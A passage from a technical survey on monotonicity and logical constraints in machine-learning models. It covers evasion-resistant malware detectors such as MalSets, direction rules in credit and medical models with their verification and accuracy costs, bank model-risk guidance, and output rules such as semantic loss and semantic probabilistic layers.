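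The ordinary network had learned to rely on events that suggest a program is harmless. These may appear only later in the log, so its score could swing back and forth before reaching the correct answer. The comparison puts that network at a disadvantage because it was trained only on complete logs, and its real-time figure comes from only 1,000 logs. Training on partial logs would not be a simple fix, because a malicious program may run for a long time before it does anything harmful, and nobody knows how to label the early part. In one example, the monotone network's score crossed the threshold after a ransomware program had produced about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files.

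### Is monotonicity necessary?

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that monotonicity is sufficient for this kind of robustness and, in a looser sense, necessary. Write P ≤ P′ if the changes available to an attacker can turn program P into P′. Let φ(P) be the program's features, f the detector's score and t the threshold. The detector is robust if no available change turns a flagged program into an unflagged one:

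if P ≤ P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ t, then f(φ(P′)) ≥ t

Two conditions guarantee this. The available changes must never lower any feature, so that φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and higher features must never lower the score. Together they give

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ t

MalConv's filler broke the first condition.

To prove the converse, Gimenez and colleagues start with any robust detector, rank programs by their scores and construct new features that follow this ranking. The detector is then a monotone function of the new features. As written, the proof assumes that an attacker's changes never lower a robust detector's score. Their definition of robustness is weaker. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it allows the score to fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

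The argument does hold for the detector's decisions. Let d(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 if it does not. Robustness means that no change available to the attacker turns d from 1 to 0. So d is a feature that the attacker can't lower, and the detector's decision is a monotone function of it. Every robust detector's decisions are therefore monotone after a suitable recoding of the features, though they need not be monotone in the original features. The proof doesn't show how to find a useful recoding, because the new feature it uses is the detector's own decision.

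Some recodings of the features are useful. If a program replaces one system function with another that does the same job, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises. A detector can't safely rely on either count alone, but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a system that learns such combinations from examples of evasive files and feeds them to a monotone network. Its guarantee covers only the kinds of change in those examples.

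Their experiments show how much a detector's resistance to attack depends on its features. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features chosen because attackers can't easily reduce them. For each detector, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files it had detected. The table gives the AUC without an attack and the share of files that stayed flagged under all eight attacks.

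| | AUC, EMBER | Stayed flagged, EMBER | AUC, chosen features | Stayed flagged, chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5% | 0.762 | 100% |

On the EMBER features, the constraint lowered the AUC and gave no protection. Some of those features are proportions, such as the share of each byte value in a file, and adding anything to a file lowers the proportion of everything else. With the chosen features, even the ordinary trees withstood nearly every attack. That result applies only to these attacks, which each had 60 seconds per file, and a more determined attacker might do better. The monotone trees' 100% result follows from the proof if attackers really can't lower any of the 40 features, but their AUC was much lower.

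### MalSets

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) introduces MalSets, an Android malware detector that reduces this problem by changing how it combines evidence. MalSets represents each app as a set S of text strings, such as the permissions the app requests and the functions it calls.

An ordinary neural network for this task has a list of numbers for each string, and its first layer adds up the lists for all the strings in the app. Each position in the resulting list is a channel. Adding the values, or sum pooling, lets harmless strings cancel malicious ones. If a malicious string contributes 4 to a channel and 60 harmless ones contribute −0.1 each, the channel's value is −2. Max pooling takes the largest value instead, so the channel stays at 4. If φⱼ(s) is the value of string s in channel j, the pooled value is

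rⱼ(S) = max φⱼ(s) over all strings s in S

and adding a set of strings A gives

rⱼ(S ∪ A) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(A)) ≥ rⱼ(S)

Max pooling also prevents weak evidence from accumulating. Sixty strings that contribute 0.1 each add up to 6 under sum pooling but give only 0.1 under max pooling.

Max pooling alone does not make a detector robust. Some channels respond to harmless strings, and the final layer, or head, may subtract those channels from the score. An attacker can then raise them by adding strings. MalSets therefore uses a monotone head, in which every weight wⱼ is zero or more:

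log-odds = b + Σ wⱼ rⱼ(S), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Additions can't lower the score, because they can't lower any channel and the score never falls when a channel rises. The part of the network that computes φⱼ needs no constraint on its weights, so it can learn complicated patterns within each string. In an ordinary network, constraining only the final layer is not enough. When Herzog and colleagues tried this, the strongest attack still worked on every piece of malware the network had detected.

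MalSets also uses a general text encoder, a pretrained model that turns any string into numbers. Most earlier detectors use a fixed list of strings, often 10,000, and ignore all others. In the test data, 85% of the distinct strings from the later period did not appear in the training year.

The test used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021 and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, they updated each detector with the true labels of the 400 apps it had classified with the least confidence, as a company with human analysts might. They then ran five attacks that inserted up to 100 fragments of harmless code into each malicious app. In the strongest attack, the attacker was assumed to have full knowledge of the detector.

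The table compares the F1 scores of four types of detector with and without the constraint. F1 combines the share of malware detected and the share of alarms that are correct into one number from 0 to 100. The scores under attack are for the strongest attack, and the monthly updates did not include the attacked apps.

| Type of detector | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Monotone, with or without attack |
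|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 0.0 | 23.9 |
| Neural network with sum pooling | 37.5 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| Max pooling with text encoder (MalSets) | 48.1 | 2.3 | 38.4 |

The constraint lowers MalSets' score by about 10 points, but MalSets still does slightly better than the ordinary trees and the ordinary sum-pooled network do without an attack. Max pooling contributes less to this than the paper's emphasis on it might suggest. The values φⱼ(s) in MalSets can't be negative, so a version with sum pooling and a monotone head is also robust. That version's F1 was 36.3.

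The text encoder helps because it lets the detector use more of each app's features. If all the features it uses from a malicious app also occur in some harmless app, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high, so it can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues report that this was true of 32% of the malware when the detector used a list of 10,000 strings, 14% with a list of 100,000 and 3% with no fixed list.

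Retraining, the remedy that Lowd and Meek recommended, narrows the gap. When the monthly updates included attacked apps, the F1 of the unconstrained version of MalSets recovered to 36.7. It fell to 30.3 if attackers kept adding code until the detector was so confident in its classification that analysts would probably not review the app. MalSets stayed at 38.4 in both cases.

An F1 of 38.4 is low in absolute terms. If precision and recall were equal, the detector would miss about 62% of the malware, and about 62% of its alarms would be false. The finding that no attack succeeded applies only to malware that MalSets had already flagged. All the results come from a single dataset.

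The guarantee covers only added features. An attacker can still lower the score by removing or disguising malicious features, and Herzog and colleagues don't study either attack. Under monotonicity, removing any feature, even a harmless one, can lower the score or leave it unchanged, so monotonicity doesn't support their description of MalSets as robust to the removal of harmless features. The guarantee also doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, for example by adding malicious features to harmless apps so that the detector learns to give those features less weight.

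## How is a direction rule built into a model, and what does it cost?

A monotone malware detector applies a direction rule to every feature, but hospitals and banks usually want such rules for only some features. For example, a lender may require that the predicted risk of default never falls as missed payments increase, but let it rise or fall with the applicant's age. Developers can build the rule into the form of the model, or train an ordinary model, search it for violations and repair them. Some rules run the other way, such as "more income must never raise the risk". Developers can use the same methods for these by reversing the sign of the feature.

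### Sign limits in linear models

Logistic regression computes the log-odds as b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, so raising feature j by one unit adds wⱼ. The model satisfies a direction rule for that feature exactly when wⱼ ≥ 0. After each training step, the program sets any negative constrained weight to zero. Because the loss is convex, this procedure, with suitable step sizes, finds the model with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy the rules.

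If a single weight is constrained not to be negative, but a negative value would fit the data best, the weight ends at exactly zero. A direction rule for asthma in the pneumonia data would therefore stop asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but it would not make asthma raise it. A weight of zero has the same effect as deleting the asthma column, so related features such as wheezing need the same constraint.

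### Boosted trees

XGBoost and LightGBM, two programs for boosted trees, let the developer set a direction for each feature. Each final group of cases in a tree, called a leaf, adds a value to the log-odds.

Suppose 150 borrowers all start with a score of 0.20, and 30 of them defaulted. The program considers splitting them by whether they have ever missed a payment. Of the 100 who have not, 10 defaulted, and of the 50 who have, 20 did. Leaving out the penalty and step size that shrink the values in practice, XGBoost gives a leaf with n borrowers and d defaults the value

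(d − 0.2n) / (0.2 × 0.8 × n)

This is −0.625 for the borrowers with no missed payments and +1.25 for the others. The values are in the right order, so the program can use the split. If the borrowers with missed payments had defaulted less often than the rest, the program would have rejected the split and tried another.

Rejecting splits is not enough, because later splits can undo the order. Suppose the program next splits both groups by income.

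| | Borrowers | Defaults | Leaf value without bounds | Leaf value with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no missed payments | 10 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| High income, missed payments | 20 | 2 | −0.63 | 0.31 |
| Lower income, no missed payments | 90 | 7 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Lower income, missed payments | 30 | 18 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Without bounds, missing a payment would lower a high earner's score from 32% to 12%. To prevent this, the program takes the midpoint of the first two values, (−0.625 + 1.25)/2 = 0.31. Later leaves on the "no missed payments" side can't go above the midpoint, and those on the other side can't go below it. Both high-income leaves end up at 0.31, which gives a score of 25%.

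The bounds guarantee the rule for the whole tree. Two borrowers who differ only in missed payments follow the same branches until a split on missed payments separates them. After that split, one can reach only leaves with values at or below the midpoint, and the other only leaves with values at or above it. Since every tree satisfies the rule, their sum does too.

The midpoint is often stricter than necessary. If the program had not split the "no missed payments" group by income, that group would have stayed at −0.625. The high earners with missed payments could then have kept their −0.63 without breaking the rule, apart from rounding. The program would still have raised them to 0.31. Later trees can correct some of this, and LightGBM offers slower methods with looser bounds. CatBoost, a third program, instead adjusts the leaf values after each round of training, as Koklev notes in *What's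 the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025).

### Neural networks with non-negative weights

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to it. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can never lower the output. To constrain only some features, the developer keeps the first-layer weights on those features and all the weights in later layers non-negative, and leaves the other first-layer weights unrestricted. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces this design to work by Archer and Wang in 1993 and explains its main weakness.

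The weakness comes from common activations such as ReLU, max(0, z). ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never falls as z rises. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and it stays convex after passing through another ReLU. The risk, measured in log-odds, can therefore rise steadily or ever faster, but it cannot rise and then level off.

Suppose the true log-odds of default are −4 with no missed payments, 0 with one and 0 with two. A convex function's value at one missed payment can be at most the average of its values at zero and two. If the network is within e of the truth at all three points, then

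0 − e ≤ ((−4 + e) + (0 + e))/2 = −2 + e

so e is at least 1, however many units the network has. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) makes the general point that such a network can fit a non-convex rising function arbitrarily badly.

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) solved this by changing the activations. When their method starts from ReLU, some units use max(0, z), others use min(0, z), and a third group limits z to the range from −1 to 1. None of these functions ever decreases, so the direction rule still holds, but min(0, z) can level off as z rises. A single unit with min(0, 4x − 4) gives −4, 0 and 0 for zero, one and two missed payments, which fits the example exactly. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous monotone function as closely as the developer wants.

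*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) builds monotone networks from ordinary ReLU units by making every weight zero or negative. Each layer reverses the direction, so an even number of layers preserves it. The reversals also turn convex shapes into ones that level off, since −max(0, 4 − 4x) equals min(0, 4x − 4). The paper proves that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function, but notes that such networks may be hard to train.

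### Lattice models

A lattice model is a look-up table that fills in the values between its entries. With two features x and y, each scaled from 0 to 1, it learns one value for each corner of a square and blends them:

f(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)a₀₀ + x(1−y)a₁₀ + (1−x)y a₀₁ + xy a₁₁

The slope in x is (1−y)(a₁₀ − a₀₀) + y(a₁₁ − a₀₁). It is never negative if a₁₀ ≥ a₀₀ and a₁₁ ≥ a₀₁, so two inequalities enforce the rule at every point in the square. The model can still learn interactions, such as debt mattering more for people who have missed payments.

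The number of corners doubles with each added feature. Twenty features would need 1,048,576 corner values and, with a direction rule for each feature, more than ten million inequalities. Developers therefore pass each feature through a flexible curve, then combine many small lattices that each use a few features. Deep lattice networks stack several layers of these curves and lattices. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, argue that lattices are too rigid, and instead train an ordinary ReLU network and repair it afterwards.

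### Searching for violations

The tool COMET looks for counterexamples, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the constrained feature and whose scores are in the wrong order. It first translates the network into logic. Each unit z = max(0, y) becomes two statements: if y > 0 then z = y, and if y ≤ 0 then z = 0. An automatic solver then searches for two inputs that satisfy all the statements and break the rule. If such a pair exists, the solver will eventually find one, so a completed search that finds none proves that the model obeys the rule.

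Sivaraman and colleagues found many violations in ordinary networks. For as many as half the cars in a fuel-economy dataset, the solver found a second input such that the network's predictions for the pair broke the direction rule. In the worst case, on another dataset, it found such an input for 98% of the examples.

COMET can correct these violations when the model makes a prediction. For a case x, it searches the cases that differ only in having lower values of the constrained features, and raises the score of x to the highest score among them. This produces an "upper envelope", which Sivaraman and colleagues prove is monotone for any original network. A "lower envelope" instead reduces scores that are too high. With several constrained features, the search has to vary them together, because correcting for each one separately can leave violations.

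The choice of envelope affects who gets flagged. Here is an invented model's score for borrowers with different numbers of missed payments:

| Missed payments | Original score | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.15, the original model flags borrowers with one missed payment but not those with two. The upper envelope flags both groups, and the lower envelope flags neither. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better. Where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, as in a hospital, the upper envelope is safer even if it fits slightly worse.

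The correction barely affected accuracy. On the fuel economy data, the mean squared error was 9.33 before the correction and 9.19 to 9.63 after it, depending on the rules. The correction added a few seconds to each prediction, which would be acceptable for a loan application but not for an antivirus program. Searching for the worst violation anywhere in the network took 48 minutes for a single feature. The correction is faster because one of the two inputs is already known.

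COMET can also add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain the network. For classifiers, it gives each counterexample the label of the training case it came from. Sometimes the rule justifies this label. If a patient with high cholesterol is healthy, an otherwise identical patient with lower cholesterol should be labeled healthy too. But if the first patient is ill, the second may not be, so the copied label is a guess.

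Retraining removed 62% of the counterexamples on average, so the network still needs the run-time correction to guarantee the rule. With both steps, COMET's error on the fuel economy data was about 9, compared with 13 to 17 for deep lattice networks. On heart disease data, the two methods were about equally accurate. These averages come from only three random splits of small datasets, so they are weak evidence of which method would do better on other data.

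Liu and colleagues (2020) avoid the delay at prediction time. They penalise violations during training, then use a solver to check whether the network's slope in any constrained feature can ever be negative. If it can, they increase the penalty and retrain until the network passes the check.

All these methods need access to the network's weights, but Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) developed verification-based testing for models that the tester can only query. The tester trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the real one, and a solver searches the imitation for violations. The tester then tries each violating pair on the real model. If the real model obeys the rule there, the tester uses its outputs to improve the imitation. A confirmed pair proves that the model breaks the rule, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the model obeys it, because the imitation may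 differ from the real model.

### How far proofs scale

No method can check every ReLU network quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a short proof of this result, which was already known. Starting from any logical formula, Wurm builds a network g(z) that outputs zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and a positive number for some z otherwise. A new input t, between 0 and 1, then enters as

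max(0, g(z) − t)

If g is always zero, this output is also always zero and obeys a direction rule for t. If g is positive for some z, raising t from zero lowers the output and breaks the rule. A fast checker for direction rules that was always correct could therefore solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem in computer science.

The result concerns the worst case, and many trained networks may be much easier to check. Wurm also shows that checking a direction rule is as hard as proving that small changes to an input keep the output within stated limits, so developers can use existing solvers for that more common task. Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid are even harder to check. Wurm considers it reasonable to build the rule in from the start or to repair violations during training.

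A model with built-in direction rules also makes other proofs cheap. If the score never falls when any feature rises, and every feature lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, then

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u)

Evaluating the model at two inputs therefore gives exact limits on its score for every case between them, however many features there are. A "mixed-monotone" network extends this to scores that rise with some inputs and fall with others. It uses a function g(x, y) that rises in x, falls in y and equals the score f(x) when both arguments are x. For any input between l and u, f must therefore lie between g(l, u) and g(u, l).

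*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) compares these limits with those from a standard method that tracks a set of possible values from layer to layer, accumulating approximation errors. With 100 inputs, the standard method's limits became extremely wide, while those of the mixed-monotone network stayed much tighter.

The largest proofs are for systems that change over time. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that certain systems stay out of unsafe states, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Rival methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. The paper's method needs to check only points on the boundary of a safe region, because the systems are monotone. An ordinary trained classifier lacks this structure, so these sizes are a poor guide to how large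 a classifier a solver could check.

### What the rules cost in credit scoring

Koklev measured the cost of direction rules on five public datasets about loans, credit cards and company bankruptcies. For each dataset, Koklev trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models with and without the rules, using the same training and test cases and the same range of settings. The "price of monotonicity" is the relative loss

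(AUC without rules − AUC with rules) / AUC without rules

For example, a 2.9% loss would lower an AUC of 0.800 to 0.777. The table also gives the performance loss in terms of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The final column comes from a separate XGBoost test in which Koklev reversed every rule.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score | Loss in AUC, rules reversed |
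|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

Adding the rules lowered the AUC of individual models by between about zero and 2.9%, and by at most about 0.2% on the two largest datasets. One model, CatBoost on German Credit, did slightly better with the rules, but the test set had only 300 borrowers and the gain was within the margin of error. A correct rule can improve a model by preventing it from learning chance patterns in the training data.

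AUC understates how much the rules worsened predictions for the Polish companies. The rules reduced AUC by only 2.0% to 2.9%, but they reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by 14% to 16%. The second measure is more informative when the bad outcome is rare, because it depends on the share of a model's alarms that are correct. Fewer than 5% of these companies went bankrupt.

Koklev suggests that the Polish models performed worse with the rules because they had many constrained features and few training cases. With only five datasets, it is hard to separate this from other explanations. Some of the 41 rules may be wrong for these companies. For example, a high ratio of sales to assets can be a sign of efficiency, but a failing company that sells its buildings also raises its ratio. Reversing the rules reduced performance only 1.6 times as much as imposing them as intended, which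 would make sense if several of the intended directions were doubtful.

Reversed rules did far more damage on the other large datasets. If a feature raises the risk but the rule allows it only to lower the risk, the model can make little use of it. On Give Me Some Credit, this affected six of the ten features, and the 21.2% loss would lower an AUC of 0.85 to 0.67. A model with reversed rules still passes every check for violations of those rules, so the checks can't detect a wrong sign.

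The small drops in performance apply to rules that the data already support. Koklev checked each direction against the training data and left features with mixed evidence unconstrained. A correct rule about asthma would have failed that check on the pneumonia records. Koklev suggests reconsidering a rule that lowers performance as much as a reversed one does, but the drop alone can't show whether the rule or the data is misleading.

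### Rules that compare two features

Lenders may also want a recent default to count at least as much as an old one. Separate direction rules don't ensure this, because a model could obey both rules while adding 0.2 to the log-odds for each recent default and 0.9 for each old one.

In a linear model, the developer can require w_recent ≥ w_old ≥ 0. For other models, the developer can recode the features. Let r be the number of recent defaults and o the number of old ones. The developer replaces these two columns with the total T = r + o and the recent count r, and applies a direction rule to each. Changing an old default into a recent one raises only r, adding an old default raises only T, and adding a recent one raises both, so the score can't fall in any of these cases. The recoding therefore enforces all three rules without excluding any model that obeys them.

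This version of the rule is strong because it requires a sixth recent default to count at least as much as a first old one. A lender might think that after five recent defaults another makes little difference, while a first old default shows that the borrower's trouble began years ago. A weaker rule would compare recent and old defaults only for borrowers who have equal numbers of each. The simple recoding can't express this weaker rule, but lattice models can handle some rules of this kind through inequalities between corner values.

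Solvers can also check comparisons. Wurm describes a general type of rule in which the score must not fall from case x to case y whenever Ax ≤ Ay, where A is a matrix. The rows of A can be any weighted sums of the features, including T and r. In the worst case, checking such a rule on a ReLU network is no harder than checking an ordinary direction rule.

### Two dangerous ends, exceptions and size

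A vital sign that is dangerous at both ends of the scale needs two features in place of one. For body temperature t, in °C, they could be:

too low = max(0, 36 − t)
too high = max(0, t − 38)

A direction rule then applies to both the "too low" and "too high" columns. Cooling from 35 °C to 33 °C raises "too low" from 1 to 3 and leaves "too high" at zero, so the score can't fall. Even logistic regression can now raise the score for both low and high temperatures. The model treats all temperatures from 36 °C to 38 °C alike, so doctors should choose the limits. The developer also has to remove the original temperature column, because the model could otherwise use it to lower the score as the patient cooled.

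Recoding doesn't supply missing evidence. In the earlier breathing example, no training patient had a rate below 12, so a feature for "too slow" would be zero for all of them, and with the usual penalty its weight would stay at zero. If a second feature covers rates above 16, a patient who takes four breaths a minute gets the same 1.8% risk as one who breathes normally. That is better than the 0.5% from the straight line, but far below a threshold of 22%. A direction rule doesn't set the size of an effect, so guaranteeing an alarm requires a floor rule.

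A feature can raise risk in one group and lower it in another. Higher blood pressure is usually a warning sign, but among patients with advanced heart failure it often goes with better survival, because a failing heart has difficulty maintaining pressure. A rule that risk rises with blood pressure would be wrong for these patients. One solution is to use two blood pressure columns, one for patients with heart failure and one for everyone else, with a fixed value in the column that doesn't apply. Each column can then have its own rule or none. If nobody knows where the direction changes, it is safer to leave the feature unconstrained, as Koklev advises for age in credit scoring.

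A direction rule also applies only when every other feature stays the same. Suppose a lender's model has direction rules for both the number of missed payments and the average delay in days. A borrower who is one day late on another payment has a higher count but possibly a lower average delay, and the lower average can reduce the risk score even though the borrower's record has become worse. Direction rules also don't cover missing values, because a blank is neither higher nor lower than a number. Boosted trees can send blanks down a separate branch, so an applicant who leaves out a bad figure may still get a lower risk score.

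### What bank supervisors expect

The main US guidance on bank models does not require monotonicity constraints, although Wurm writes that regulation imposes them in credit scoring. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention monotonicity or direction rules.

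The guidance instead describes good practice in general terms. It recommends that banks document a model's design and assumptions, have independent experts challenge them, and compare predictions with real outcomes. Where a theoretical justification is impractical, it suggests interpretability measures or comparisons with other models. It covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they still can for unsafe practices or violations of law.

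A second US agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued the same guidance to the banks it supervises. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

In July 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) added a section on machine learning to its guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The section covers governance, data, mathematical methods, explainability and use. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that banks must justify the factors that drive a model's predictions, and that their validation teams must question whether the model's complexity is worthwhile. In June 2026 the ECB (2026)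 stressed that its supervisory guides are not binding.

Direction rules can help a bank meet these expectations, because they let it state in advance whether a factor such as missed payments raises or lowers the score and prove that the model complies. The bank would still have to justify each direction with evidence from outside the model.

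## How can logical rules be imposed on a model's outputs?

Unlike direction rules, output rules limit which labels a model can give together. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, give the example of a network in a car that looks at the road and judges three things: whether the light is green, whether the road is clear and whether the car may go forward. The rule is

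(green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward

or "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car may go forward". It forbids only one of the eight possible combinations: green, clear and not forward. It does not forbid driving through a red light, which would take a second rule, forward ⇒ green.

Suppose the network gives "green" a probability of 0.9, "clear" 0.9 and "forward" 0.2, and treats the three as independent. The forbidden combination then has probability

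0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.648

A system that accepts every label above 0.5 will output exactly this combination.

### Penalising violations in training

Developers can impose the rule as a soft constraint by penalizing violations during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the semantic loss as minus the log of the probability that the labels obey the rule. Here the probability of breaking the rule is 0.648, so the loss is −ln(1 − 0.648) = −ln 0.352 = 1.04. It would be zero if the labels were certain to obey the rule. Developers multiply the semantic loss by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary loss.

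With three labels, a program can list every allowed combination, but 41 labels have about two trillion combinations. The program therefore compiles the rule into a circuit of cases that don't overlap. The traffic rule holds if the light is not green, if it is green but the road is not clear, or if all three labels are true:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.352

In the circuit that represents a rule, each "or" becomes an addition and each "and" becomes a multiplication. The calculation takes time proportional to the circuit's size, and some rules need enormous circuits.

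The semantic loss doesn't specify which label should change. Gradient descent moves each label's log-odds in proportion to the gap between its current probability and its probability given that the rule holds. For "forward" these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.57, so training raises its probability. For "green" they are 0.90 and 0.72, so training also lowers the probability that the light is green. The ordinary loss can correct this if the image is labeled, but nothing corrects it on an unlabeled image.

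The semantic loss can still be useful on unlabeled images. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labeled images and many unlabeled ones, with the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Adding the loss raised accuracy from 78% to 98%. When every image was labeled, the loss made almost no difference. The labels all satisfied the rule and the network already fitted them, so the penalty was nearly always zero. A soft constraint affects a network only through the inputs used in training, and it has no further effect once the outputs for those inputs satisfy the rule.

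In a harder test, the network had to find the shortest path across a small grid by deciding which of 24 links to use. It got 86% of the individual links right, but only 7% of its outputs were connected paths between the right two points. The semantic loss raised the share of valid paths to 70%, so 30% of outputs still broke the rule.

### Removing the forbidden combinations

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, impose the rule as a hard constraint. Their semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) replaces the last layer of the network. If q(y) is the probability that the network would otherwise give to a combination of labels y, the layer outputs

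p(y) = q(y) · c(y) / Z

where c(y) is 1 for allowed combinations and 0 for forbidden ones, and Z is the total probability of the allowed ones. In the example, Z is 0.352. "Forward" rises to 0.2/0.352 = 0.57, and "green" falls to (0.9 − 0.648)/0.352 = 0.72, as does "clear". The network now obeys the rule, partly by doubting the light.

If "forward" had started at 0.05, the two most likely allowed combinations would instead have been "green, not clear, not forward" and "not green, clear, not forward", at 37% each. Both are harmless, because the car stays where it is. But suppose the rule is "red means stop" and a network gives "red" 0.7 and "stop" 0.05. The layer's most likely output is then "not red, don't stop", at 85%, which satisfies the rule but sends the car through a red light.

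This can't happen if the condition is an input rather than something the network has to predict. SPL rules may refer to inputs as well as labels. If the traffic light transmits its colour and a separate sensor confirms that the road is clear, the layer takes both as fixed and raises "forward" from 0.2 to 1. The output rule then works like a floor rule with a minimum of 1.

The guarantee also applies only to whole combinations. If "forward" starts at 0.15, the layer gives "green" and "clear" 0.68 each and "forward" 0.48. A system that accepts each label above 0.5 would then accept "green" and "clear" but not "forward", which is again the forbidden combination. To obey the rule, the system has to choose the most likely whole combination, which here has all three labels true.

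Ahmed and colleagues repeated the grid test and added two others. In one, a network predicts how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from how they rank six others. In the other, a network finds the easiest route across a map from the video game Warcraft II. The table shows the percentage of outputs that obeyed the rule and the percentage that were completely correct.

| | Grid: valid | Grid: correct | Sushi: valid | Sushi: correct | Warcraft: valid | Warcraft: correct |
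|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 7.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| With semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 | 69.8 | 15.0 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| With SPL | 100 | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 |

Besides making the networks obey the rules, the SPL made them more accurate, partly because it can also learn which labels tend to occur together. But 62% of the grid paths it predicted were wrong even though they obeyed the rules.

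### Rules for road scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured how often networks break such rules when nothing enforces them. The dataset has 22 videos of road scenes, 41 possible labels for each object, and 243 rules such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". The rules reduce the two trillion possible combinations of labels to about five million. The team trained six video networks that were among the best at the time. More than 90% of the networks' predictions broke at least one rule, whatever the threshold, and 99% did at a threshold of 0.9.

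Many of those violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictory ones. Two of the rules require every object to have a type and nearly every object to have a location, so a prediction with no labels breaks both. Raising the threshold removes labels, which should make contradictions rarer, yet the violation rate rose. The average prediction also broke about two rules, as an empty prediction would. Still, all six networks sometimes labeled a light both red and green.

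Training with soft constraints often improved accuracy slightly but never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. These constraints were penalties based on fuzzy logic, which gives each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For the traffic rule, one version of fuzzy logic takes the largest of the values for "not green", "not clear" and "forward", which is 0.2, and another adds them to get 0.4.

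Correcting the finished predictions removed every violation. Like rules that run outside a model, this method works even when nobody can change the network. At first, a solver searched for the fewest label changes that would satisfy all the rules. This took about a millisecond but made all six networks less accurate. In the traffic example, changing any one of the three labels is enough, so counting changes can't determine which label to correct. When the solver instead avoided changing labels that the network usually got right, accuracy did not fall. The best network, with both a penalty and a correction, scored 31.8 out of 100 on a standard detection measure, compared with 30.8 for the same network with neither.

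More recently, Bortolotti and colleagues trained a network with an SPL that enforces the ROAD-R rules. The network can't break any of them, but its F1 was only 0.31 out of a possible 1, so it still makes many errors that the rules allow.

The rules also depend on label quality. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every labeled object obeyed, so they dropped "nothing can move towards and away at once" because some labels were wrong. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) adds that some vehicles in the data are labeled both incoming and outgoing, and argues that any real application would need a rule against this.

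### Right answers from wrong concepts

So far, the training data has included labels for the light and the road. Often it includes only the final decision, and the network has to learn the intermediate concepts without labels. Suppose the labels record only whether the car went forward, and under a fixed rule it does so exactly when the light is green and the road is clear. Because the rule treats the two concepts alike, a network could output "clear" when the light is green and "green" when the road is clear, and every decision would still be correct.

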